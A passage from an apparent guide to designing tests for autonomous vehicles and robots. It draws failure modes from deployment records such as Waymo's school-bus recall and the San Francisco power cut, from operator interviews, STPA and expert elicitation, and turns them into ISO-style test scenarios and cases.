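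Waymo said on its form that the first known event was on 22 September and that its own monitoring had found it. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA learned from the press about an incident that happened in Atlanta on that date, and opened an investigation in October. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

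The number of events depends on who counted. The recall form lists 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the defect, and no collisions. The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, had documented 19 passings by the time of the recall. Five of them came after Waymo reassured the district about its updates in a letter of 5 November, though some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. By late January the district's count had reached 23, and Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after the recall.

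One of the later events had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The bus cameras showed that the assistant's answer was wrong, but in Waymo's own log the exchange might look like a success, since the car sent a query, received an answer and continued its trip.

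A simulated collision rate would have missed both failures, because the cars hit nobody. High recall for school buses would not have helped either, because the cars had slowed or stopped and so had probably detected the bus. The cars would also have passed any scenario that ends once the car has stopped. The tester has to keep the bus at the kerb for as long as children take to board, place other traffic around it, and fail any car that moves before the stop arm folds in. Running that test on the August release would probably have exposed the software fault. To find the January failure, testers would also need working remote assistants who answer from the same pictures they see in service.

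### Complaints from emergency services

In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) warned of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare and called the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the system lacks an ability it needs even if no part is broken.

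San Francisco had described the same problem three and a half years earlier. In January 2023 the city's transport authority wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, about emergency calls over driverless cars that blocked traffic. That August, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported that the stops lasted from minutes to hours, using city records because Cruise did not disclose its own figures. The commission still approved Waymo's commercial service without requiring reports of such obstructions, and San Francisco objected to this omission when it requested a rehearing. For a tester in 2023, the complaints were therefore better evidence than any official statistic.

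The reports were also incomplete. The 2023 letter warned that they probably covered only a fraction of the stops, since most came from late at night, when few people were about, and many witnesses would not think to call. Bias could also have increased the number of reports, because the city was contesting the companies' expansion at the time, and both officials and residents had a reason to report events they might otherwise have ignored.

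Police officers now have their own formal record, the notice of noncompliance, which they can issue to a manufacturer when its vehicle breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger. Officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, so it may never learn of a notice that the manufacturer failed to forward.

A car that stops in front of a fire engine scores well on a collision metric and may score well on detecting the engine, even while blocking the crew. The relevant test is a staged emergency scene with cones, flares, hoses and a firefighter giving hand signals, in which testers measure how long the crew takes to get past the car. In one run, the car should already be inside the scene when the crew arrives, because a car that correctly stays out of emergency scenes may still be unable to leave one.

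### Remote-assistance logs and the San Francisco power cut

Remote-assistance logs should be the best guide to which situations are difficult for a system, but outsiders rarely see them. California's utilities commission collects related data on "stoppage events", which are stops of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Companies usually claim that these data are confidential. Waymo did so in January 2026, when commissioners asked about a power cut the month before, but it released some numbers three weeks later.

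The power cut began on 20 December 2025, after a fire at an electrical substation, and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Reconstructing the sequence of events requires two filings to the commission, Waymo's (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

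| Time | What happened | Whose record |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it | Fire department |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car; it arrives 40 minutes late | Fire department |
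| 17:32 | Fire crews set out for a burning building; a Waymo car blocks one unit, and at 17:53 a dispatcher is still on hold to the company | Fire department |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of obstruction peak | Transport agency |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they logged 1,593 stoppage events. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo says some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. The company did not publish how long the stops lasted or where they occurred, and the SFMTA had no access to that information. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold.

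The number of stops that count depends heavily on the definition. The DMV's new reports on immobilised vehicles cover only stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve or drive the car. By that definition, at most about 63 of the 1,593 stops would count. A car that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove off on a remote assistant's advice would not appear in the reports.

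Before the power cut, a tester might well have measured how often a car crosses a dark junction correctly. The score would have been high, since Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 successful crossings that day. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and described an "operational management failure". Testers would have had to test the whole service, cars and assistants together, under a surge of requests to find this failure in advance.

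### The same failure in numbers

The figures in this example of the arithmetic behind such a surge are invented, because Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. If a fleet has 400 vehicles and each needs one minute of help every two hours, there are 200 requests an hour. These take 200 minutes of work, enough to occupy 200/60 ≈ 3.3 assistants.

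In a power cut, each vehicle sends six requests an hour, for a total of 2,400 an hour. Each request still takes an assistant one minute, so the company needs 2,400/60 = 40 assistants.

Suppose it has six assistants on shift, nearly twice the normal requirement. Together they can answer 360 requests an hour, so a queue builds once the 400 vehicles average more than 360/400 = 0.9 requests an hour each, less than double the usual rate. During the first ten minutes of the power cut, every vehicle sends one request, the assistants answer 60, and 340 vehicles are left standing in the road. The last of them waits nearly an hour more (340/6 ≈ 57 minutes).

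This failure appears only when many vehicles need help for the same reason at the same time, which staffing based on average demand does not account for. Testing a single vehicle cannot reveal it, because a lone test car has an assistant to itself. The car stops for about a minute at each dark junction and then drives on, however often the tester repeats the run.

The calculation can underestimate how many assistants a company needs. Stanford CIS noted that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. If working in order raises the time per request from one minute to two, the company needs 80 assistants.

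A certifying body can ask for the number of vehicles, the time per request and the highest plausible request rate, and then have the company send a simulated surge to its real assistance desk. The company can pass by adding staff or by reducing the number of requests. After December, Waymo mainly reduced requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an alert. California's rules now require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, but the Assembly's paper mentions no limit on how long a stranded vehicle may wait.

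### From a record to a failure mode

Reports become useful once the tester has reduced them to a short list of failure modes, each with a cause that a test can reproduce. This takes four steps.

The tester first codes each event by entering it in a table with the same fields every time: what the vehicle did, what it should have done, what started and ended the behaviour, who lost how much time or suffered what harm, and who reported it. Behaviour and cause need separate fields. In Austin, "passed a stopped school bus" describes both the autumn software fault and the wrong answer of 12 January, and a team that coded only the behaviour would have concluded that the November correction had simply failed. Where nobody knows the cause, "unknown" is a better entry than a guess. Having two people code a sample independently also helps, since their disagreements show which fields are ambiguous.

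The next step is to merge duplicate reports by time, place and vehicle. For the power cut, the SFMTA treated several calls about one obstruction as a single incident and identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight. Its four sources contributed 45 reports in total, so a few incidents must have reached the city by more than one route. It is also easy to mistake a count of stops for a count of vehicles. SFCTA's account of a hearing in March 2026 mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number in the area. That figure evidently comes from the 1,593 stops.

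All 42 incidents also came from one power cut. They count as one event in an estimate of how often such failures happen, but as 42 in an estimate of the damage.

To find the contributing conditions, the tester compares the failures with similar situations that went well. Dark traffic lights alone cannot explain the San Francisco stoppages, because Waymo's cars crossed them for about five hours before requests surged, and the company says its procedure had worked in smaller outages. The size of the outage, the number of cars and the speed of the assistants' answers are better candidates. In the school bus case, Waymo's engineers noticed that the rate of passings had increased and traced the change to the August software release.

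The last step is to estimate exposure, the number of opportunities for the failure. For school buses, the right measure is the number of encounters between a robotaxi and a bus with its stop arm out. Miles driven, which companies now have to report in California, are a poor measure because a car can drive all night without meeting a school bus. Austin's 23 passings would be a failure rate of 1.2% if there were 2,000 encounters and 0.1% if there were 20,000, but no public record gives the true number. The SFMTA found six incidents on the Saturday before the power cut and 42 on the day itself. That suggests a sharp increase, but the number of people on the streets and their willingness to complain may also have changed.

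A finished entry might read: "When an outage makes many vehicles ask for help at once, assistants fall behind and vehicles wait in traffic lanes, where they delay emergency crews." The entry includes a condition, a behaviour, a mechanism and a consequence, so a tester can build a scenario from it, even without a reliable estimate of how often the failure occurs. That estimate matters more for deciding how many tests to run and how much weight to give each one.

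### Limits of deployment records

Records cover only systems already deployed, in the places where they run. California, Arizona and Texas account for most of the crashes in the federal data. The Assembly's paper describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit in California, so a benchmark drawn from that state's commercial service would mostly test whether a newcomer shares Waymo's weaknesses. A competitor with different software may fail in ways the records don't show. The maker of the first drone to inspect bridges has no service records and would have to use records from similar machines, which may not fail in the same ways.

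Records also become outdated as software changes. One release introduced the software fault in the school bus case, and Waymo says another fixed it less than three months later. The scenario is still worth keeping as a regression test, but the autumn's failure rate applies to software that is no longer in use.

A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because reporting depends on who is watching. Austin could document its cases because its buses have cameras, and a district without them might have had just as many passings without knowing of any. During the power cut, the SFMTA's staff prioritized service over paperwork, and the agency considers its count of disrupted buses and trams far too low. Records are therefore likely to be least complete for the worst emergencies. San Francisco's emergency planners must also prepare for a major earthquake, with gas fires, broken roads and evacuation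 routes that must stay clear, and no robotaxi fleet has yet been through one.

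## Drawing failure modes and performance standards from operators

Deployment records show only the failures that somebody noticed and wrote down. Operators can fill some of the gaps because they remember near misses that nobody reported and can describe good work, which incident records rarely cover. For a machine without a service history, the people who do the job today may be the best source available.

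*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who judged fog by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see below the fog. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 am, she expected no take-offs until after lunch. Her rule was valuable, but nobody would put it in an official procedure, so testers have to ask operators for such rules. A general question such as "How do you judge fog?" may not bring them out.

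### Whom to ask and how many

The tester should read the manuals and procedures before interviewing operators. Hoffman, who had studied interpreters of aerial photographs, remarks that it would have made no sense to spend an expert's time on questions like "What is limestone?"

An organisation asked for experts tends to send its most senior people or those with time to spare. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, warn that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill. The best people may be too busy, and some dislike talking about their work. Hoffman uses a scale adapted from the craft guilds, on which a journeyman can do a day's work unsupervised and an expert can also handle rare and difficult cases. He places people on it by combining career interviews, performance measures and colleagues' ratings.

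The tester mostly wants experts for failure modes, because they have seen the rare cases. Journeymen matter as much as experts for performance standards, since a standard that only the best people can meet would exclude most of those who now do the job. Both groups should include people in every position around the system, from remote assistants to those who only share the street with it. Hoffman also interviews clients, who use what the practitioner produces. For the bridge drone, the client is the engineer who reads the inspection report and decides whether to close a lane.

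The number of operators to interview depends on how rare the knowledge is. If one operator in ten has encountered a particular failure, the chance that none of n randomly chosen operators has encountered it is 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 35% with ten interviews, and it takes 29 to bring it below 5%. For a failure that half the operators have encountered, five interviews are enough to get below 5%. The calculation applies to each role separately, because taxi drivers can't report what only remote assistants see. It also assumes that anyone who has encountered the failure will mention it.

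### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview about one difficult incident from the operator's past. Klein and his colleagues developed it by interviewing fire crew commanders. They chose difficult incidents because routine work becomes automatic and therefore hard to explain, while experts have no special knowledge to use in a completely new situation.

The commanders rarely reported comparing options. They recognised a situation as typical and considered the typical response first. One commander, who had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered and rejected the usual harness and then a second piece of standard equipment, before imagining the rescue with a ladder belt and settling on that. Asking someone who decides this way to list the pros and cons of each option would produce an account of reasoning that never took place, so most of the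 questions concern what they noticed and expected.

Suppose a tester interviews a fire captain about driverless cars. The interview has four stages.

1. **Choosing the incident.** The interviewer asks for a recent case in which experience mattered or somebody made a mistake. Klein and MacGregor usually look for incidents from the previous three months, but found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year. The captain chooses a night when a driverless car stood in a narrow street between her engine and a burning house.
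2. **Hearing the story.** She tells it from beginning to end, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible.
3. **Building a timeline and a map.** The engine arrived at 2:10 and the car left at 2:16, but water reached the fire at 2:13. When the interviewer asks how, the captain explains that her crew carried the hose past the car by hand. The company's log would show a stop of six minutes, but it would not show that the crew had lost three people to hose-carrying.
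4. **Probing each decision.** The interviewer returns to the moments when somebody could have acted differently and asks about each one. The probes in the table come from Klein and MacGregor, and the questions apply them to this case.

| Probe | Question for the captain | Use in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | How could you tell that the car was not going to move? | What a crew can read from outside the car |
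| Goals | What were you trying to do then, and did that change? | The outcome to measure |
| Earlier cases | Did this remind you of another incident? | Related scenarios |
| Missing information | What did you need to know and could not find out? | Signals the car should give |
| Hypotheticals | What if the car had reversed? | Variations of the scenario |
| Novice mistakes | What might a new captain have done wrong? | Cases in which people will not make up for the machine |

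Answers to the hypotheticals can change the scoring rule. If the captain says that reversing would have been worse because a second engine was coming up behind the car, then a test that rewards the car for any movement is wrong.

In one application, researchers asked experienced paramedics how they recognised heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. The list of cues the paramedics gave became the basis for a training video. A certifying body could use such a list to check whether a machine's sensors can detect the same cues.

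The method relies on memory, so the tester should compare the account with logs and, if possible, with that of a second witness. Klein and MacGregor note that "why" questions can lead people to claim more insight into their own thinking than they have, so the tester should use such questions with particular care.

### Tracing unsafe control actions

Past incidents are no help with a machine that works in a new way. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the commands that people and machines give one another. Analysts look for ways a command, or the lack of one, could cause an accident even if no part has failed. The Department of Defense includes STPA among its methods for planning tests of autonomous systems. Engineers can do the analysis alone, but operators know more about how people really use the system.

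The group first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as injury to a child, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car passing a school bus whose stop arm is out. It then draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. For a robotaxi, the remote assistant sends permission to the car, and the car sends pictures to the assistant.

Operators can correct this diagram by adding what crews do when the official route fails. The official way for a fire crew to get a car moved may be through the company's hotline, but during the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers waited on hold and one crew moved a car itself.

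The group then goes through each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the assistant's permission to drive on, the result might look like this:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The car blocks an ambulance while it waits for permission |
| Somebody gives it when it creates a hazard | The assistant lets the car pass a bus that is loading children |
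| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Permission arrives just after the bus puts out its stop arm |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car treats an old permission as still valid when the bus stops again |

The power cut and the school bus event of 12 January are real cases for the first two rows. The group can find cases for the other two rows without waiting for an accident.

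In the final step, the group works out what could cause each unsafe action. Remote assistants might explain that the stop arm is hard to see from a certain camera, that the picture lags, or that they feel pressure to answer quickly. Each plausible cause becomes a candidate scenario.

STPA has drawbacks. A system with 15 control actions gives 60 combinations to consider before anyone looks for causes, and the analysis doesn't show how often any of them will happen. The diagram can also limit what people think of. Klein and MacGregor cite research in which people given a framework to help them recall the parts of a problem judged the framework more complete than it was. They also warn that experts who don't normally think in a formal notation may misrepresent their work if forced to use one. It is therefore better to collect the operators' incidents before showing them the diagram, and to leave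 the notation to the analyst.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Interviews and STPA do not supply reliable numbers, and some of the numbers a benchmark needs, such as how often a robotaxi meets a school bus with its stop arm out, are not in any public record. In structured expert elicitation, experts estimate such numbers, and the tester gives more weight to experts who do well on similar questions with known answers. The best-known version is mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model.

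For each question, an expert gives three values, which the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers to many questions will fall into these ranges in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

Suppose a bus driver and a transport planner each answer ten test questions, such as how long children took to board at a certain stop last March. The tester knows the answers from records that neither has seen.

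| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bus driver | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Planner | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The tester measures the mismatch between the observed shares s and the expected shares p as

I = Σ s ln(s/p).

This gives 0.075 for the driver and 0.751 for the planner. For an expert who judges uncertainty well, 2NI roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where N is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.68 for the driver (2NI = 1.5) and 0.002 for the planner (2NI = 15). The planner was overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside ranges meant to contain nine of them.

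Cooke's method then multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can earn a high weight by giving ranges as wide as "between zero and a million". In this case, the driver would still receive almost all the weight.

These weights are only as good as the test questions, because someone who estimates boarding times well may have no idea how many requests a fleet will send in a power cut. The tester should also keep the result as a range and replace it once somebody has counted the real encounters.

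### Human proficiency as a baseline

Many trades already have standards that people must meet before they may work alone. The Department of Defense recommends using such standards as a baseline for autonomous systems. A standard may set the proficiency required of a trained person, measure how well people do particular tasks, or describe how reliably they complete the work under operational conditions. Testers apply it by giving qualified people and the machine the same task under the same conditions and comparing the results.

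Suppose ten licensed inspectors each examine a bridge with 50 known cracks. They find between 33 and 46, with a median of 41. The drone from the earlier example finds 38, or 76%. It does better than the weakest inspector but worse than the median, so whether it passes depends on which of the two the certifying body uses as the standard.

Different inspectors tend to miss different cracks, so next year's inspector may find what this year's missed. A fleet of identical drones will probably miss the same kinds of crack on every bridge, every year. Matching the weakest licensed inspector's total is therefore not a sufficient standard, even though a bridge owner can already hire that person. The certifying body should also compare results by type of crack. If all 12 cracks the drone missed are under the deck and most inspectors found them, the drone has a serious weakness that the totals don't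 show.

The Department of Defense lists several limits to this approach. A suitable human standard may not exist, or it may not apply to a machine. Tests designed for people focus on what people get wrong and assume they can do the rest. A driving examiner does not check whether a candidate can tell a real pedestrian from a picture of one on the side of a van, but a machine may fail to do this. Middleton adds that there are no historical measures of system capability for functions such as perceiving, reasoning and deciding, because people used to perform them.

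Human standards can also be hard to adapt to new abilities. A drone might photograph the same joint every week, but a standard written for an inspector's yearly visit doesn't specify how much that should count. Some standards need an expert to interpret them, such as a requirement to handle an aircraft "smoothly". Using several examiners helps to show how much the verdict depends on the examiner, although grading by operators has other problems. The department's guidebook describes planned tools for applying human standards, but they were still in development in September 2025.

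### How emergency responders shaped NIST's robot tests

The best documented example of operators shaping tests began in 2004, when NIST and the Department of Homeland Security set out to create standard tests for robots that search collapsed buildings. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) reports that the work started with three workshops, which NIST held between November 2004 and February 2005 with the National Guard and members of 20 Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) search and rescue task forces.

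The responders decided that robots would be most useful for reconnaissance and the first search for victims. They then described what a robot needed in order to help, working at first from three disaster scenarios and from ways into a building, such as a doorway or a two-inch bore hole. By the third workshop, this was too vague to ensure everyone pictured the same thing, so the organisers introduced 13 categories of robot, from small ones that a responder throws into a room to ones that swim in fast water.

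The workshops produced 103 requirements. The planned record for each included a way to measure it, a minimum acceptable value, a target value, and a curve showing how much the responders valued improvements between the two. Many concerned matters that a laboratory test of detection or movement would leave out:

- A deployment can last ten days, and the team must support itself for the first 72 hours, so the robot needs spare parts and simple tools.
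- Responders may have to do routine maintenance on a rubble pile.
- The operator must be able to read the display in complete darkness and in direct glare.
- The robot's lights must be adjustable, because strong light washes out the video at close range.

To choose which tests to develop first, NIST had 13 task forces mark which robot categories each requirement applied to. Each task force had one vote, however many members it had sent. The answers depended heavily on the type of robot. Only two task forces thought a robot thrown into a room needed to be able to free itself, but 11 thought so for a robot that surveys a wide area.

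A requirement reached the first tier if the number of categories it applied to had a mean of at least 8.105 (the mean for all requirements), a median of at least 10, a maximum of at least 12 and a minimum of at least 8. Only 21 of the 103 requirements passed, and NIST added five more because the same tests could measure them.

Under the rule's condition on the minimum, one task force could exclude a requirement by marking only seven categories. A requirement that was vital for only one type of robot could not pass, even if all 13 task forces agreed on it. Eight of the ten logistics requirements passed, including weight and setup time, partly because every robot has to be carried and set up. The rule suited NIST, which wanted widely applicable tests first and planned a second wave for the rest. A certifying body that wants to prevent rare but serious failures should not copy it.

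The responders stayed involved after the workshops. *DHS/NIST Response Robot Evaluation Exercises* (Jacoff and Messina, 2007) describes events at responders' training sites, where the responders tried robots alongside the engineers who built them and refined their own stated requirements. At another exercise, in Maryland, responders operated more than 20 different robots and tried candidate tests for communications, mobility, sensors and ease of use, according to *Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Jacoff and Messina, 2007).

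By September 2025, the project had developed more than 50 test methods, standards committees had published more than 20 of them, and over 500 people had taken part in exercises to validate the methods (NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots*). Some of the published standards closely match the early requests. One covers how teams pack robots into their equipment stores, and another measures radio range beyond the line of sight.

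The tests measure what a robot can do but have no universal pass mark. Each fire service or bomb squad combines 10 to 20 of them and sets the level of performance it needs. Organisations also use the tests to train and assess the people who control the robots. A tester could therefore run an autonomous drone and a skilled pilot through the same course to get a human baseline where no written standard exists.

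Many of these robots are remotely controlled, so the programme is better evidence that operators can help design practical, repeatable tests than that they can foresee how autonomous software will fail. NIST's summary gives the number of tests and participants but no figures on whether robots with high scores do better at real disasters. That link would need to be checked, as it would for any other metric.

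### Estimating how many failure modes are missing

After the interviews, the tester has a list of failure modes but no obvious way to know how many are missing. Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch carry marks.

Suppose two panels of operators work separately. The first lists 24 failure modes and the second lists 20, with 12 in common, so together they have listed 24 + 20 − 12 = 32. The first panel named 12 of the second panel's 20, or 60%. If that is also its share of all failure modes, its 24 are 60% of the total, and the total is

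24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

About eight failure modes are therefore still missing. This estimate is very uncertain because the lists are short. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from the 32 already listed to about 48.

The calculation assumes that the panels find failure modes independently and that every failure mode is equally easy to find. Both assumptions fail when the operators have the same training and similar experience. Suppose there are 60 failure modes, but 20 arise inside the software and no operator on either panel would think of them. The panels would still produce lists of 24 and 20 with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 40, so the tester would expect eight missing failure modes when 28 were missing.

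The estimate can also be too high, because the panels may describe the same failure in different words. If the tester misses two of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 24 × 20 / 10 = 48. Two people should therefore match the lists independently.

Shared blind spots are harder to correct because they don't show up in the lists. Comparing the operators' list with one from another source, such as incident records or an STPA by engineers, helps because that source is likely to have different blind spots. Even then, the estimate is best used as a reason to keep looking. If two panels produced the same 24 failure modes, the formula would give a total of 24 with nothing missing, but the panels might agree only because they trained at the same academy.

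### Objections to operator testimony

Operators generalise from memorable events. Klein and MacGregor accept that vivid and recent events come to mind most easily and distort people's judgements of likelihood. The critical decision method may make this worse, since the interviewer asks for striking incidents. The distortion does little harm if the tester uses the interviews to learn what can happen and takes frequencies from records. For example, a fire captain's account of a street blocked by cars is good evidence that this can happen, but the tester needs records to estimate how often it does.

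Operators may also defend current practice, asking for a machine that works as they do out of habit or fear for their jobs, which could exclude a better design. The tester can guard against this by asking what result they need and what harm follows without it. In the NIST workshops, responders wanted to receive information from deep inside a collapsed building, but they did not specify whether the robot should use a cable or a radio. Similarly, the tester might replace a demand that a driverless car have a person inside to speak to fire crews with a limit on how long a crew waits for the car to move. Some operators will still exaggerate, which is a reason to include people with different interests, such as passengers and residents.

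Operators also disagree, often because they are imagining different conditions, as the responders were before NIST introduced its 13 categories. The tester should first ask each side to describe the case it has in mind. If bus drivers want the car to wait well back from the bus and police officers want it to keep the junction clear, both may be right about different streets, and the benchmark needs a scenario for each. The results should report any disagreement that remains. Silence can be more misleading than disagreement because, according to Klein and MacGregor, experts may be unwilling to contradict one another in public. Interviewing them separately before any group meeting reduces this problem.

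Operators may not foresee failures that no human would make, and this is the hardest objection to answer. No taxi driver would have predicted the rounding fault that made the Pony.ai car shut itself down. More interviews would not uncover such failures, and capture–recapture would not show that they were missing. They have to come from engineers, fault searches in simulation and records from similar machines.

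Operators can still judge the consequences of a failure once they see it. A tester can play them a recording of a machine that stops, drives on or misreads a signal for reasons no human would have, then ask what they would do next and who might get hurt. A firefighter doesn't need to understand rounding errors to see immediately that a car shutting down across a fire station entrance is worse than one shutting down in a car park.

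## Turning operational knowledge into repeatable tests

The tester gets a list of failure modes in plain words from records and interviews. Two laboratories could build different tests from the same list, so the tester has to specify where everything is positioned, what happens and when, and which response counts as a pass. Each detail makes the test easier to repeat, but also narrower than the problem the operators described.

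Suppose the list includes this entry: "When a police officer directs traffic at a junction with working lights, the car obeys the light instead of the officer and drives into traffic the officer has waved through." The details of the example below are invented.

### From a failure mode to a scenario

The tester starts by writing out a sequence of events. A driverless car approaches a junction on a green light. An officer in the middle of the junction turns to face the car, raises a palm and waves the cross traffic through. The car should stop and wait until the officer waves it on.

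The car can also fail by staying put when the officer waves it through a red light. It is in no danger, but it blocks a junction that the officer is trying to clear, perhaps for an ambulance. The tester also needs scenarios in which the car should ignore a raised arm, such as when a pedestrian hails a taxi. Without them, a car that stops for anybody with an arm in the air would get a perfect score.

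ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, covers the next steps in its standard ISO 34505. The standard applies to driving systems of Level 3 and above, which do all the driving for at least part of a trip. ISO names frequency, criticality and complexity as criteria for judging scenarios. For the hand signals, the judgements might look like this:

| Scenario | Frequency | Criticality | Complexity |
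|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, officer stops the car | Rare | High: the car enters moving traffic | Medium |
| Red light, officer waves the car on | Rare | Medium: the car blocks the junction | Medium |
| Pedestrian hails a taxi at a green light | Common | Medium: the car brakes for no reason | Low |
| Two officers direct different lanes | Very rare | High: the car may follow the wrong officer | High |

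Frequencies should come from records or calibrated estimates, while traffic officers are better placed to judge criticality. It is safer to include every highly critical scenario and use frequency to decide how many test cases each one gets than to multiply the three judgements together. Multiplying them could put a rare but deadly scenario at the bottom of the list, much as NIST's vote did with the needs of a single type of robot.

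ISO also has testers relate each scenario to the system's requirements and its operational design domain. If the maker has excluded police-controlled junctions from the domain, the scenario is still needed, because an officer may take over a junction while the car is on its way there. The expected result is then that the car recognises it has left its domain and either stops somewhere safe or asks for help.

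### Parameters and ranges

Parameters are the features of a scenario that the tester can vary. Each needs a range drawn from a source, or the tester will tend to choose whatever values are easy to stage.

| Parameter | Values | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Light and signal | Green and "stop"; red and "go" | The failure mode |
| Traffic behind the car | None; one car two seconds behind | Records of rear-end collisions |
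| Officer's clothing | Dark uniform; reflective vest; raincoat | Police dress rules |
| Officer's position | Centre of the junction; the car's lane; kerb | Interviews with traffic officers |
| Lighting | Day; dusk; night with street lights | Operational design domain |
| Speed of approach | 20, 30 or 40 km/h | Speed limits in the domain |
| Distance from the stop line when the signal starts | 30, 40 or 60 m | Interviews, and the limits of braking |

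The last range can include cases that the car cannot pass. At 40 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in the second it might take to recognise the signal. It then needs another 12 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², the rate that California counts as hard braking. A car that is 15 metres from the line when the officer's palm goes up cannot stop in time at that rate. The tester has to leave such cases out or write a different expected result for them, such as stopping short of the officer.

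The table allows 2 × 2 × 3⁵ = 972 combinations. Testing each one ten times would take almost 10,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a test track. A common shortcut is pairwise testing, in which every value of one parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. Eighteen well-chosen combinations are enough for this table. They would include a raincoat at dusk, for example, but might miss a failure that occurs only when an officer in a raincoat stands at the kerb at dusk. The tester can therefore run all 972 in simulation and add any that look suspicious to the 18 on the track.

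### From a scenario to a test case

ISO distinguishes a test scenario from a test case, which adds what somebody needs in order to run the scenario and judge the result. A test case needs an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, test platforms and an expected result. One of the 18 might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | HS-014, version 2 |
| Objective | Find out whether the car obeys an officer who stops it against a green light, and goes on obeying |
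| Inputs | Dry road at dusk; officer in a raincoat at the centre of the junction; car approaching at 40 km/h; palm raised when the car is 40 m from the stop line |
| Steps | The light stays green as the car arrives, turns red after 15 seconds and green again after 30; the officer keeps the palm up and waves the car on after 45 |
| Platforms | Test track and simulator |
| Expected result | The car stops before the line, never brakes harder than 5 m/s², stays there until the wave and moves off within 5 seconds of it |

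The test changes the light during the wait because, in the school bus case, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped correctly and then drove on. A car might similarly treat the second green light as new permission to go. The limit on braking protects the driver behind. Traffic officers would supply the five-second figure, since they know how long they can hold up a junction for one hesitant driver.

On the track, a dummy with a motorised arm can stand in for the officer, so nobody gets hurt. A roadside sensor starts the arm when the car is 40 metres from the line, which keeps the timing the same in every run. But the car's software may not classify the dummy as a police officer. To check, the tester can park the car 40 metres away and compare how the software classifies the dummy and several real officers giving the same signal. Officers signal differently, so it is better to film a few of them and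 program the dummy with their gestures than to use one textbook movement.

After each run, the tester compares what happened with what the test case specified. ISO covers this step in a separate clause. If the arm went up at 31 metres instead of 40, the run is not valid evidence for this test case, whether or not the car passed.

The number of runs depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch, and the arithmetic is the same as for interviews. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, the tester needs 29 runs. For 18 test cases, this comes to 522 runs, or 87 hours at ten minutes each. A tester without that much time might run the most critical cases 29 times each and the others five times each, accepting that five runs reliably reveal only failures that occur about half the time or more.

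### The DECISIVE drone tests

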